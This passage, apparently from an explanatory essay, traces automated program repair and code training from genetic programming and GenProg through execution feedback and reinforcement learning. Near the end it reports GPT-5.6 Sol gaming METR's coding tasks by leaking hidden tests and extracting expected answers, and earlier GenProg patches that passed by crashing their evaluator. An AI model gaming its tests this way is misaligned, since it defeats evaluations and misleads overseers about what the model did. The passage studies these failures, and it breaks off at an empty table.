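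PushGP solved its 17 tasks without crossover. The researchers used the settings that had worked best in earlier studies, which rely on a mutation operator that inserts and deletes instructions throughout the program. So crossover, the exchange of branches that Cramer and Koza made central to genetic programming, is apparently not essential to it.

### Why larger programs are hard

These exercises need a few lines of code each. Larger programs are much harder to evolve, partly because there are so many of them. If a language has f functions that each take two arguments, and t terminals, then the number of different trees with n functions is

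$$N(n) = C_n\, f^{\,n}\, t^{\,n+1}, \qquad C_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}$$

where $C_n$ counts the possible tree shapes. The formula x² + x + 1 needs three functions. With addition, subtraction, multiplication, x and 1, there are 5 × 27 × 16 = 2,160 trees of that size, and 20 of them are correct, so blind guessing would succeed after 108 tries on average. With ten functions there are about two trillion trees. Each further function multiplies the number by a factor that approaches 24, and 24³ is 13,824. For a search that simply tried everything, the whole increase in speed between the first and last of Koza's computers would therefore pay for about three more functions.

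Evolutionary search is meant to avoid trying every possibility by following small improvements. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained why this often fails. In difficult problems, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, which Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon". The landscape then consists of flat tables with cliffs between them, and a search that takes small steps wanders without gaining any information. Knowing which of two attempts is better helps only if good attempts tend to lie near other good ones.

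A program's score often stays flat as its code gets closer to correct, then jumps. Yuan and Banzhaf specify their toy program with four examples: the inputs 3 and 3 should give 0, 2 and 5 should give 7, 8 and 1 should give 9, and 6 and 6 should give 0. A program that only adds its inputs passes two of these. Wrapping the addition in an if-then-else with the wrong condition, such as whether the first input is 0, still passes two. The score rises to four only when the condition tests whether the two inputs are equal.

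Partial credit can also favor the worse program. The constant program 0 also passes two of the four examples, although it contains much less of the solution than the addition. If nine examples out of ten had equal inputs, the constant would score 90% and the addition 10%, and a search that selects programs by total score would soon discard the addition.

Programs also tend to keep growing while their fitness stays the same, a problem called bloat. One explanation is that most changes to working code do harm, so code that has no effect can protect a program. Suppose a program has five working parts and another 15 that have no effect, perhaps because the program multiplies their result by x − x. Three out of four random changes will hit a useless part and do no damage. Children of this program keep their parent's score more often than children of a compact one, so the useless code spreads.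 Bloated programs take longer to run, and later changes are less likely to reach the code that matters. Yuan and Banzhaf write that the known methods for controlling growth usually give unsatisfactory or even worse results.

The search also has to run every candidate in every generation. Hernandez and colleagues used populations of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations and tested each program on 50 of the 200 examples. A run that never succeeds therefore executes programs 60 million times. This is practical if each execution takes a fraction of a millisecond, but not if each one means running an operating system's full test suite or training a neural network.

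### What the defenders reply

Lexicase selection addresses the problem of misleading credit. When nine examples out of ten have equal inputs, it would still choose the addition over the constant one time in ten, when the unequal example comes first. It can also work with less testing. Hernandez and colleagues report that on the second suite, standard lexicase selection solved 13 tasks, while a version that tests programs on only a random sample of the examples in each generation solved 17. The time saved on testing allows more generations.

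Defenders also reply that if most mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the score unchanged, a population can drift across Minsky's flat regions until it is one step from an improvement. In the toy program, wrapping the addition in an if-then-else that tests whether the first input is 0 does not improve the score, but a single further change, replacing that 0 with the second input, solves the task. Code that has no effect could similarly provide material for later changes, and some experiments do seem to find solutions faster when the representation allows such code.

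This reply is in tension with efforts to limit bloat. Yuan and Banzhaf's fitness rule prefers the shorter of two programs with equal scores, which counts against that first neutral step. Drift also has no direction. It works well when an improvement is one or two changes away, but if the improvement needs five particular changes and none of the first four raises the score, the chances of finding each change multiply, much as they did for Friedberg.

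Yuan and Banzhaf try to limit both problems by building a program in stages. Their system starts with the best of a batch of random programs and searches for a patch that improves it. A patch is a short series of replacements, insertions and deletions. The improved program becomes the new starting point. If no patch helps, the system makes a random alteration and continues. A patch can contain several edits, so it can cross a small flat region. Because each patch is short, the program has less opportunity to swell. They took the idea from programmers who write a simple version first and then extend it.

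They report that the method outperformed several other kinds of random search by a large margin as the required programs grew. Their tests used two small languages, one for manipulating lists and one for transforming text, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would carry over to C or Python. The stages do not require a random first program, though, and other researchers have used the same kind of search, known as genetic improvement, on existing human-written software.

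## Evolutionary repair of existing software

Evolutionary repair starts from a program people have already written. Most of that program works, so the search does not have to find all of it by chance. This is also a closer precedent for a system that edits its own code, which would start from working code too. The best-known tool of this kind is GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair bugs in C programs.

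### How GenProg works

GenProg needs the program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing ones stand for the behavior that a repair should keep. Take an invented function from an online shop. A coupon should take 10 off any order of 50 or more, but the programmer forgot the minimum:

```c
int price(int total, int coupon) {
    if (coupon)
        total = total - 10;
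    return total;
}
```

Suppose the shop has three tests. Orders of 80 and 30 without a coupon should cost 80 and 30, and they do. An order of 30 with a coupon should still cost 30, but the function returns 20.

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe how GenProg would search for a repair.

1. It locates the fault by recording which statements each test reaches. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, and one that both kinds of test reach gets 0.1. Here the subtraction gets 1, while the `if` and the `return` get 0.1 each, so GenProg picks the subtraction five times out of six.
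2. It mutates the chosen statement. With equal probability it deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement in front of it, or replaces it with such a copy. An earlier version also swapped statements, but swaps succeeded up to ten times less often, so the researchers dropped them.
3. It scores each candidate by the tests it passes, and the tests that originally failed count double. To save time, it runs all of those but only a random tenth of the others, and it runs the full set only on the candidates with the best scores.
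4. It selects parents by tournament and crosses them. Each candidate is a list of edits, so crossover joins two lists and drops each edit with a probability of one half. The search then mutates parents and children and repeats the scoring.
5. When a candidate passes every test, the search stops. An optional last step trims the patch by removing edits that it does not need to pass.

GenProg copies code only from the program it is repairing, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has often got it right in another. It also copies a statement only to places where its variables are in scope. With this rule, fewer than 10% of candidates failed to compile on a new set of bugs, compared with 32% in earlier work.

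In the shop example, a random first mutation deletes the subtraction 28% of the time, so a population of 40 would almost certainly contain that patch. That patch passes all three tests, so the search stops, even though the coupon no longer does anything. A fourth test, checking that an order of 80 with a coupon costs 70, would have exposed the problem. The original function passes that test.

The patch is an example of test overfitting, because it passes the tests used in the search without doing the task they are meant to check. The right repair would add `total >= 50` to the condition. GenProg would not find it even with more time, because it copies whole statements and no statement in this program contains that comparison.

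### The 2012 results

To find bugs that mattered to real developers, Le Goues and colleagues searched the histories of eight open-source C programs, including Python, PHP and the network analyser Wireshark, for changes that made the program pass a test it had failed before. This gave them 105 bugs in programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. For each bug, they ran ten searches in parallel on rented computers. Each search had a population of 40 and stopped after ten generations or 12 hours, or as soon as any of the ten searches succeeded.

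GenProg reportedly repaired 55 of the 105 bugs. All the runs together cost $403, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average, including an hour's wait for a machine. For comparison, the researchers cite Tarsnap, a backup company that had paid outsiders an average of $17 per non-trivial fix.

They compared only two of the patches with the developers' own and left a study of patch quality to future work. In one case, six Python tests depended on whether the date "70" means 1970. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing, along with a table and a flag that those lines used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the table and the flag, which only waste a little memory.

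### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the 414 patches that GenProg had produced for the 55 bugs and checked the programs' output. Only 110 patches passed the tests that were supposed to have validated them, and 37 of the 55 bugs had no patch that passed.

The errors were in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not whether the image was right. The script that ran PHP's tests is written in PHP, and the researchers' set-up ran it on the patched version of PHP. The set-up also read only part of the exit code, and that part is zero after a crash. A patch could therefore pass by breaking the interpreter so badly that the test script crashed. GenProg had reported repairs for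 28 PHP bugs, but only five of those had a patch that really passed the tests. The set-up had unintentionally let the program under repair run its own evaluator, and the search found patches that exploited this. The same could easily happen with a system that edits its own code.

A patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug. Qi and colleagues judged five of the 110 patches correct, and these covered two bugs. By that count, the experiment spent $403 to repair two bugs. It could not have repaired all 105, because 36 of them were deliberate changes to what the program does. The 2012 paper compares two patches with human work. One was among the five correct patches, and GenProg found the other only with hints from programmers about where to look and what to copy.

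Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting one return or exit. As in the shop example, usually only the failing test used the buggy feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty check against oversized numbers, which brought back a known security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. A patch for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

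To see how much evolutionary search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a return. Kali tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements. This produced at most 1,700 candidate patches for any bug that Kali patched. Qi and colleagues compared Kali with GenProg and two other tools: RSRepair, which makes random edits without evolving them, and AE, which works through possible edits in a fixed order.

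| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts. Qi and colleagues do not recommend it for fixing bugs, since three out of 105 is a poor record, but they think its patches can help a programmer find the fault, because many change the same line that the developers changed. Le Goues and colleagues had also expected developers to inspect every patch, and they cite evidence that even a wrong patch can shorten the work. A loop that runs without people, however, would have nobody to inspect the patches.

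Better tests alone did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and repeated the runs that had produced bad patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests that exposed those patches too, it found none.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg's edits could not produce most of the correct patches. SPR, a tool with a richer set of edits, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those. They also cite a study of more than 7,000 human changes to open-source programs, in which only 3% to 17% of the changes could have been built from existing lines of code.

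The second explanation is Minsky's flat landscape again. Most of these bugs came with a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed every test but one. A candidate either passed that test or failed it, which left no partial successes to select. Evolutionary search is little better than random search under those conditions, and RSRepair's developers reported that its random search found patches faster than GenProg.

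### Held-out tests

Qi and colleagues judged the patches by reading them and by writing new tests to expose the bad ones. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting without such judgement, by using tests held out from the search. Their group included Claire Le Goues, who had led the 2012 study.

The researchers tested GenProg on 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six small C exercises in an introductory course. Each exercise had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment, and a program called KLEE generated most of the second by finding inputs that reach every branch of a correct solution. GenProg searched for patches using the first set, and the researchers then checked those patches with the second.

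GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given for 60% of the programs, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. RSRepair (here under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) patched 57% of the programs, and its median patch also passed 75% of the held-out tests. Evolving the patches gave little advantage over random edits on these exercises too.

The damage depended on how many tests a program already passed. Programs that failed many tests tended to gain more than they lost, but when a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix it. This is discouraging for self-improvement, which has to keep working on programs that are already good.

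Searching with more of the instructor's tests gave better patches, but the source of the tests also mattered a great deal. When the researchers swapped the two test sets and had GenProg search with KLEE's tests, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests. In one exercise, students had to write a function that returns the middle of three numbers. One student's version failed when the third number was the middle one and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made the function return the third number in nearly every case where the first is larger than the second. The patch passed all six of KLEE's tests because only one of them has a first number larger than the second, and the third number is the right answer in that test. It passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's version had passed six.

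Smith and colleagues also tried two remedies. Trimming patches made no difference, although shorter patches might be expected to be less tied to particular tests. Taking a majority vote among several patches for the same bug did not help GenProg either, presumably because the patches tended to be wrong in the same places.

The students overfitted as well. A grading program showed them how many of the instructor's tests their code passed but not what the tests were, and they could resubmit as often as they liked. Their final versions often failed held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. This counts in the tools' favour, although beginners are a low standard for comparison.

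One response to having too few tests is to generate more. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports trying this on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests changed which patches the tool produced, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into right ones. One difficulty is that a test needs a correct answer as well as an input. In the shop example, a tool could generate an order of 80 with a coupon and use the old function's answer, 70, which is right. It could just as easily generate an order of 40 with a coupon, for which the old function returns 30 and the right answer is 40. A test that expected 30 would reject any patch that fixed the bug.

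### When the old program is the standard

That difficulty mostly disappears if the old program is correct and the aim is to make it faster, because the old program can supply the right answer for as many test inputs as needed. Selection can also reward a speed gain as small as 2%, whereas a repair with only one failing test to fix gets full credit or none.

The best-known success involves Bowtie2, a program that finds where short pieces of DNA belong in a reference genome. It has about 50,000 lines of C++ and was already a leading tool. In *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Harman evolved a version that was 70 times faster on average and found slightly better matches.

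Langdon (2015) explains in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* that the whole improvement consists of changes to seven lines. The search took roughly one day on one processor. It targeted output from one type of scanner at the Broad Institute, which produces 36-letter sequences. The factor of 70 was measured on sequences that the search had not used, so it does not reflect memorisation of the test data, but those sequences came from the same type of scanner.

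The gain was far smaller on public benchmarks with sequences of 100 to 400 letters, where the evolved versions were 27% faster on average (range 8% to 46%). The share of sequences they placed correctly fell by as little as 0.2 percentage points on some benchmarks and by about 2.5 on the longest sequences. The search had specialised Bowtie2 for the data used to evaluate it. Langdon acknowledges this and would normally advise running the search again for each new kind of data.

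Bowtie2's later development provides some independent evidence that the changes were sensible. Over the following two and a half years, its developers made more than 700 changes by hand, including three of the seven evolved changes, possibly without knowing of the earlier work. Langdon applied the remaining four to the new release, and it became faster too.

Researchers have done similar work on software for graphics cards, the chips that run most neural networks. Langdon and Lam (2015), in *Genetically Improved BarraCUDA*, made another DNA-matching program up to three times faster on some data. A survey by Langdon, Lam and colleagues, *Genetic improvement of GPU software*, includes an experiment in which genetic programming converted ordinary C code from gzip into code that runs in parallel.

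Random edits to a large program can sometimes produce something useful. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them production software, and found that more than 30% of the changes left every test passing. This held across programming languages and for edits to both source code and machine-level instructions.

If 30% of random edits are harmless, a search can make a long series of edits by keeping the harmless ones as it goes. Ten random edits made at once would have about six chances in a million of all being harmless, if they act independently. A search that tests each edit before making the next would need about 33 tries to collect ten harmless ones. This gives some support to the idea that a population can drift across Minsky's flat regions.

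Kali's results suggest that many of these edits may instead have broken something that nobody tested. Schulte and colleagues argue against this. They found only a limited relation between the share of harmless edits and how much of the program the tests cover, and they report that the altered programs often still did their original job. But coverage measures only whether a test runs a line, not whether it checks the result. Most of the libtiff scripts never checked the image, yet they would have counted as covering all the code they ran. The 30% therefore probably includes both harmless changes and damage that the tests missed.

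### Repair after GenProg

By 2015, the tools with better results on GenProg's 105 bugs were using more than the tests. Prophet learned what successful patches tend to look like from a large collection of human patches, and used this to rank candidate patches for testing. Qi and colleagues report that it repaired 14 of the bugs correctly, compared with GenProg's two. In June 2025, the conference that had published their analysis gave them a plenary session for its most influential paper award.

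By then, language models had taken over much of the patch writing. A language model has been trained on a very large number of human repairs, and it can write a condition such as `total >= 50` even if nothing like it appears in the program. Repair tools built on these models usually keep GenProg's outer loop of proposing a patch, running the tests and trying again, but most don't use a population or crossover.

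Test overfitting also occurs in repair tools that do not use evolution. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, found it in patches from tools that analyse a program's logic to work out what code would make the tests pass.

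## Learning from compilers and tests

GenProg reduced each run of a program to a score. The third premise of the 2015 argument is that running a program should also yield information that helps repair it, as an error message helps a programmer.

A system can use feedback from compilers and tests to repair a draft program, choose among several drafts, or change the weights of the model that writes them. Repairing and choosing improve only one program, while changing the weights affects every program the model writes afterwards.

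### Kinds of execution feedback

The shop function that GenProg would have broken takes 10 off any order with a coupon, although the offer requires an order of at least 50. The table lists what the function's author could learn from each kind of feedback, roughly from least to most informative.

| Feedback | Result for the shop function | What its author learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles or not | It compiles | Nothing about the discount |
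| Share of tests passed | Two of three | Something is wrong |
| Error message with line number | None, since the code compiles and runs | Nothing here, but the place to look if a name were misspelt |
| Failing input with expected output | An order of 30 with a coupon should cost 30 and costs 20 | The discount should not apply to this order |
| Full trace | `total` is 30, the condition holds, `total` becomes 20, the function returns 20 | The subtraction causes the wrong price |

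Even the trace doesn't contain the rule that the discount starts at 50. A programmer with no other evidence could just as well exclude orders of exactly 30. The rule has to come from a description of the task, which a language model usually has but GenProg never had.

The order in the table isn't strict, because an error message gives a location in the code and a failing test shows the intended behavior. Error messages can also point to the wrong line. In one student's C program, the main function lacks a closing brace at line 13, but the compiler reports the error at line 18, the end of the file. In another program, the compiler reports an error at line 9, but the mistake is in line 5, which declares a variable with the wrong type.

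### Repairing programs that do not compile

*DeepFix* (Gupta, Pal and colleagues, 2017) describes a recurrent network trained to fix compile errors, such as a missing brace, in students' C programs. One part of the network reads the program, and another writes the fix, using attention to look back at any token of the program. The second part has little to copy because it writes only a line number and a new version of that line. An ordinary program then puts the line in place.

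Gupta and colleagues made DeepFix's training data by damaging up to five statements in programs that compiled. DeepFix proposes one fix at a time and keeps it if the compiler gives no more error messages than before. It then looks for the next error, for up to five rounds. It rejects fixes that drop names or keywords from the original line, because otherwise it could remove an error by deleting the line.

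The test set consisted of 6,971 broken programs for 93 exercises, and the network had never trained on the exercise it was tested on. DeepFix repaired 27% of the programs completely and another 19% partly. A complete repair means only that the program compiles, and nobody checked whether it solved the exercise. The first round of repairs removed 4,447 of the 16,743 error messages, and the next four rounds together removed 919. DeepFix repaired 56% of programs with errors that the researchers had inserted, so these errors were evidently easier to fix than the students' own.

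On the artificial errors, the network got 87% of tokens right, but only 65% of its fixes were entirely correct. Karpathy's network also had difficulty getting every token right.

DeepFix used the compiler only to accept or reject fixes and did not use its error messages. Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, measured what the messages add. They trained an LSTM-based model with and without the compiler's message and line number. On artificial errors, both versions repaired about 71% of faulty lines. On the students' programs, the version without messages repaired 34.0% completely, and the version with messages repaired 62.5%. Yasunaga and Liang conclude that without the messages, the model learned superficial patterns in the artificial errors. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the two versions differed only in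 their feedback.

Their full system, DrRepair, also links each name in the error message to the places it occurs in the code. With these links and about 1.5 million extra training examples, it repaired 68.2% of the programs.

The artificial errors remained a weakness. Programmers forget parentheses mostly in nested expressions, for example, whereas a program that damages code at random removes them anywhere. Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, had a model learn to make realistic mistakes. Their method uses a fixer, a breaker that does the opposite, and a critic, which is a compiler or parser that detects errors. Each round has four steps:

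1. The fixer tries to repair real broken programs, and the critic picks out the successful repairs.
2. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, learning to turn the repaired program back into the broken one.
3. The breaker damages a large number of good programs, and the critic picks out those that are really broken.
4. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

On short pieces of Python from GitHub, the initial fixer repaired 62.0% of programs with syntax errors. One round raised this to 88.0% and a second to 90.5%. Without the breaker, two rounds reached 88.6%, so most of the gain came from training on real errors that the fixer had already repaired. A similar method from machine translation, which does not check the model's outputs, did about 10% worse. On the students' C programs, Yasunaga and Liang started from DrRepair, which scored 66.1% in this evaluation, and reached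 71.7%. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) reports that a later system, Iaso, reached 78.8%.

So a model can improve by training on data it partly generates itself, as long as something reliable checks the data. The check in this case was weak. For the Python programs, a repair counted as successful if the result had no syntax errors and differed from the original by fewer than five edits. The edit limit was a substitute for checking that the program's meaning hadn't changed, which Yasunaga and Liang acknowledge is hard to do automatically.

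### Repairing and choosing with language models

Large language models made it possible to repair code without training a special network. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues put a few worked examples of debugging into the prompt. They ran the model's program, gave the model feedback and asked for a new version, repeating this for up to ten rounds. Most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

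They compared several kinds of feedback on two tasks: translating C++ functions into Python and solving MBPP, a set of small Python exercises. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-4.

| Feedback | Codex, translation | GPT-4, translation | Codex, exercises | GPT-4, exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Right or wrong | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
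| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and an explanation of the code | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and a trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

In three of the four columns, the bare verdict accounts for most of the gain. Seeing the test results adds between one and eight percentage points. The last row is weak evidence about the value of real traces, because the models wrote these traces without running the program. The models also wrote the explanations.

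Running the code made a large difference. When GPT-4 judged its translations without running them, it solved at most 78.4% of the problems, barely more than with its first drafts. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident about their own code.

The comparison with the first draft favors debugging, though, because the model got up to ten further attempts. In the translation task, the same tests provided the feedback and determined the score. Retrying without the feedback would also have improved the results somewhat.

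A better comparison for debugging is choosing among several drafts. Codex wrote ten drafts of each Python exercise. Chen and colleagues discarded the drafts that failed the one test shown to the model, ran the rest, and chose a draft with the most common result. This raised the share of exercises solved from 61.4% to 72.2% without any debugging, while debugging a single draft reached 70.8% at best. Debugging the chosen draft raised the share to 75.6%, so the two methods partly complement each other.

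Choosing by majority works if correct drafts agree and wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. This was apparently not true of GenProg's patches.

### Repairs compared with fresh drafts

Whether to repair a draft or write a new one is partly a question of budget. Suppose that a fresh draft solves a problem 20% of the time and that there is enough money for ten programs. The model could write ten fresh drafts. It could also write five drafts and try once to repair each one that fails. If a repair succeeds with probability $r$, the chances of getting at least one working program are

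$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\bigl[\,0.8\,(1-r)\,\bigr]^{5}$$

The two plans are equally likely to succeed when the repair rate $r$ is 20%. The second plan succeeds 94% of the time when $r$ is 30%, and 81% of the time when it is 10%. A repair is therefore worth trying only if it is more likely to work than a fresh draft.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, but real problems differ in difficulty. If the model solves half of the problems with 40% of its drafts and the other half never, the average is still 20% per draft, but ten drafts would solve only about half of the problems. A repair that sometimes worked on the other half would then solve problems that no number of fresh drafts could. But repairs of the same draft tend to fail together. If the draft uses the wrong algorithm, each repair is likely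 to keep it.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with real models. They compared the success rate of drafts plus repairs with that of the same total number of fresh drafts. On 300 problems from APPS, which range from introductory exercises to competition tasks, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with ten drafts and one repair of each as with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well as with 22 fresh drafts. GPT-4's largest gain from repair in any setting was 8%. The trends were similar when they counted the text the models generated, including explanations of errors, instead of the number of programs.

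The pattern fits the point about shared mistakes. Generating more initial drafts consistently made repair more worthwhile, but attempting more repairs of each draft was usually not worth it. It is also hard to predict when repair will help, because both repairs and fresh drafts are more likely to work on easy problems.

Olausson and colleagues suspected the models had trouble working out what was wrong with their programs. To test this, they asked 16 people to explain the errors in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using these explanations. The success rate was 52.6%, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. On competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in seven. The people sometimes said they were unsure, but GPT-4 never did.

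In this experiment, GPT-4 could see the test results in both cases, and only the diagnosis differed. Execution feedback helps only as far as the model can interpret it, and the models of 2023 had mostly not been trained to do that.

### Training on the results of execution

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring actions more likely. For code, the model writes a program, a computer runs the tests, and the result becomes a reward $R$. In its simplest form, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

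$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{program}\mid\text{task})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes this program for this task, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and $b$ is the model's current average reward on the task. Suppose a working program earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and 20% of programs work. The average reward is then −0.6. A working program scores 1.6 above the average, so training makes it much more likely, while a failed one scores 0.4 below, so training makes it slightly less likely.

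Training penalized Karpathy's network very little for a wrong variable name, whereas here the same mistake can lose the model the whole reward. But if none of the model's programs ever work, every reward is −1, the same as the average, so the model learns nothing. This is the same problem as Minsky's flat landscape. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and ordinary training on text provides one.

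An early attempt, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction* (2018), repaired about as many of the student programs from DeepFix as DeepFix did. *CodeRL* (2022) applied reinforcement learning to writing whole programs with CodeT5, a language model with 770 million weights. The reward came from unit tests, which are small tests of single functions or programs. One reward for a whole program doesn't show which parts earned it, so CodeRL also trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the test results and provide more detailed signals. At the time, the system beat much larger models on APPS and MBPP.

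Successful compilation alone is a poor reward. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) describes a training method that doesn't use tests but needs an additional network to penalise code that strays from the request.

In these methods, the model learns from a numerical reward. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also gave it the feedback as text. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 programming competition problems. The model gets up to three attempts at each problem. After each failed attempt, it sees which of the public tests failed, along with any error messages. A separate set of private tests determines the reward, which is 1 if the final program passes everything and −1 if it doesn't. The private tests prevent the model from earning the reward by copying the expected answers from the feedback into its program.

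The table shows the percentage of new competition problems solved when the model writes three programs per problem. In the middle column it writes them independently, and in the last column it receives the feedback between attempts.

| Model | Independent drafts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
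| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback made almost no difference, and it slightly hurt the smaller Llama model and GPT-4o. This agrees with what Olausson and colleagues found. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program even when the feedback showed an error. After training, feedback raised the larger model's score by about ten percentage points.

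The trained models used the feedback on their own code, rather than simply trying three different programs. When Gehring and colleagues replaced that feedback with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer of their errors. Imitation was much less effective than reinforcement learning. After being trained to imitate successful dialogues, the larger model solved 27.2% of the problems, no more than before.

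This and the DrRepair experiment are the clearest support for premise 3. Running a program yields information that helps repair it, but a model may need training before it can use that information.

The gain shrinks when the model can make more attempts. When the larger model could write 100 programs per problem and submit ten, training raised its success rate only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which would hinder any search that depends on variety.

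By 2026, reinforcement learning from execution was an established way to train coding models. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) notes that CodeRL, RLEF and similar methods train a model to write programs but not to write new tests. In the system it describes, an Auditor reads a draft program and writes tests aimed at it, and a Fixer repairs the draft. Unlike the older test generators for repair tools, the model has the problem description, so it can work out the expected answers, although it can get them wrong.

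Current models are far more capable than those in these experiments. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of practical command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several agents (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Agents get execution feedback during this work, since they can see the output of each command before choosing the next. But we can't tell from the score how much of this ability came from rewards for passing tests, because larger models, better data and better scaffolds may also have contributed.

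### What tests and proofs can establish

Tests cover only finitely many inputs, however well a model uses them. The shop function takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years.

No program can decide for every other program whether it is correct, although such a program would be better than compilers and tests. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

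To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes the shop's prices correctly. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a second program that runs P, discards the result, and then calculates the right price. The second program is correct if P stops, and never returns a price if P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether P stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

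The theorem assumes unlimited memory. In principle, a checker could go through all the states of a real computer, but there are far too many for this to help.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct. Suppose the shop function applies the discount only if there is a coupon and `total >= 50`. If both conditions hold, the function returns the total minus 10, and otherwise it returns the total. Both results match the offer, so this argument covers all 2⁶⁴ inputs. Proofs for large programs take much more work, but some exist. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification.

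The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to self-improving programs than it may seem. A system that modifies its own code could accept only the changes it can prove correct, without having to decide whether every possible program is correct. It would lose some good changes this way. Getting the specification right is harder. If somebody had mistakenly written down the offer as "orders over 50", a proof would only show that the function matched this specification, and the function would still be wrong.

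### Models that game their tests

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not it does the task. A mild form of this problem appeared in early RLEF experiments. The model sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the final one, presumably because only the final attempt counted, and Gehring and colleagues had to add a small penalty. GenProg's patches to PHP had also exploited their evaluator, but GenProg found them by random edits and carried nothing over to the next bug. A model that learns such a trick stores it in its weights and may use it on other tasks.

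In a recent example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods, than with any other public model it had tested using the same scaffold.

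In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. RLEF used private tests to prevent the model from copying answers, which works only if the model cannot access them.

The cheating made the time horizon almost impossible to measure:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
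|---|---|---|
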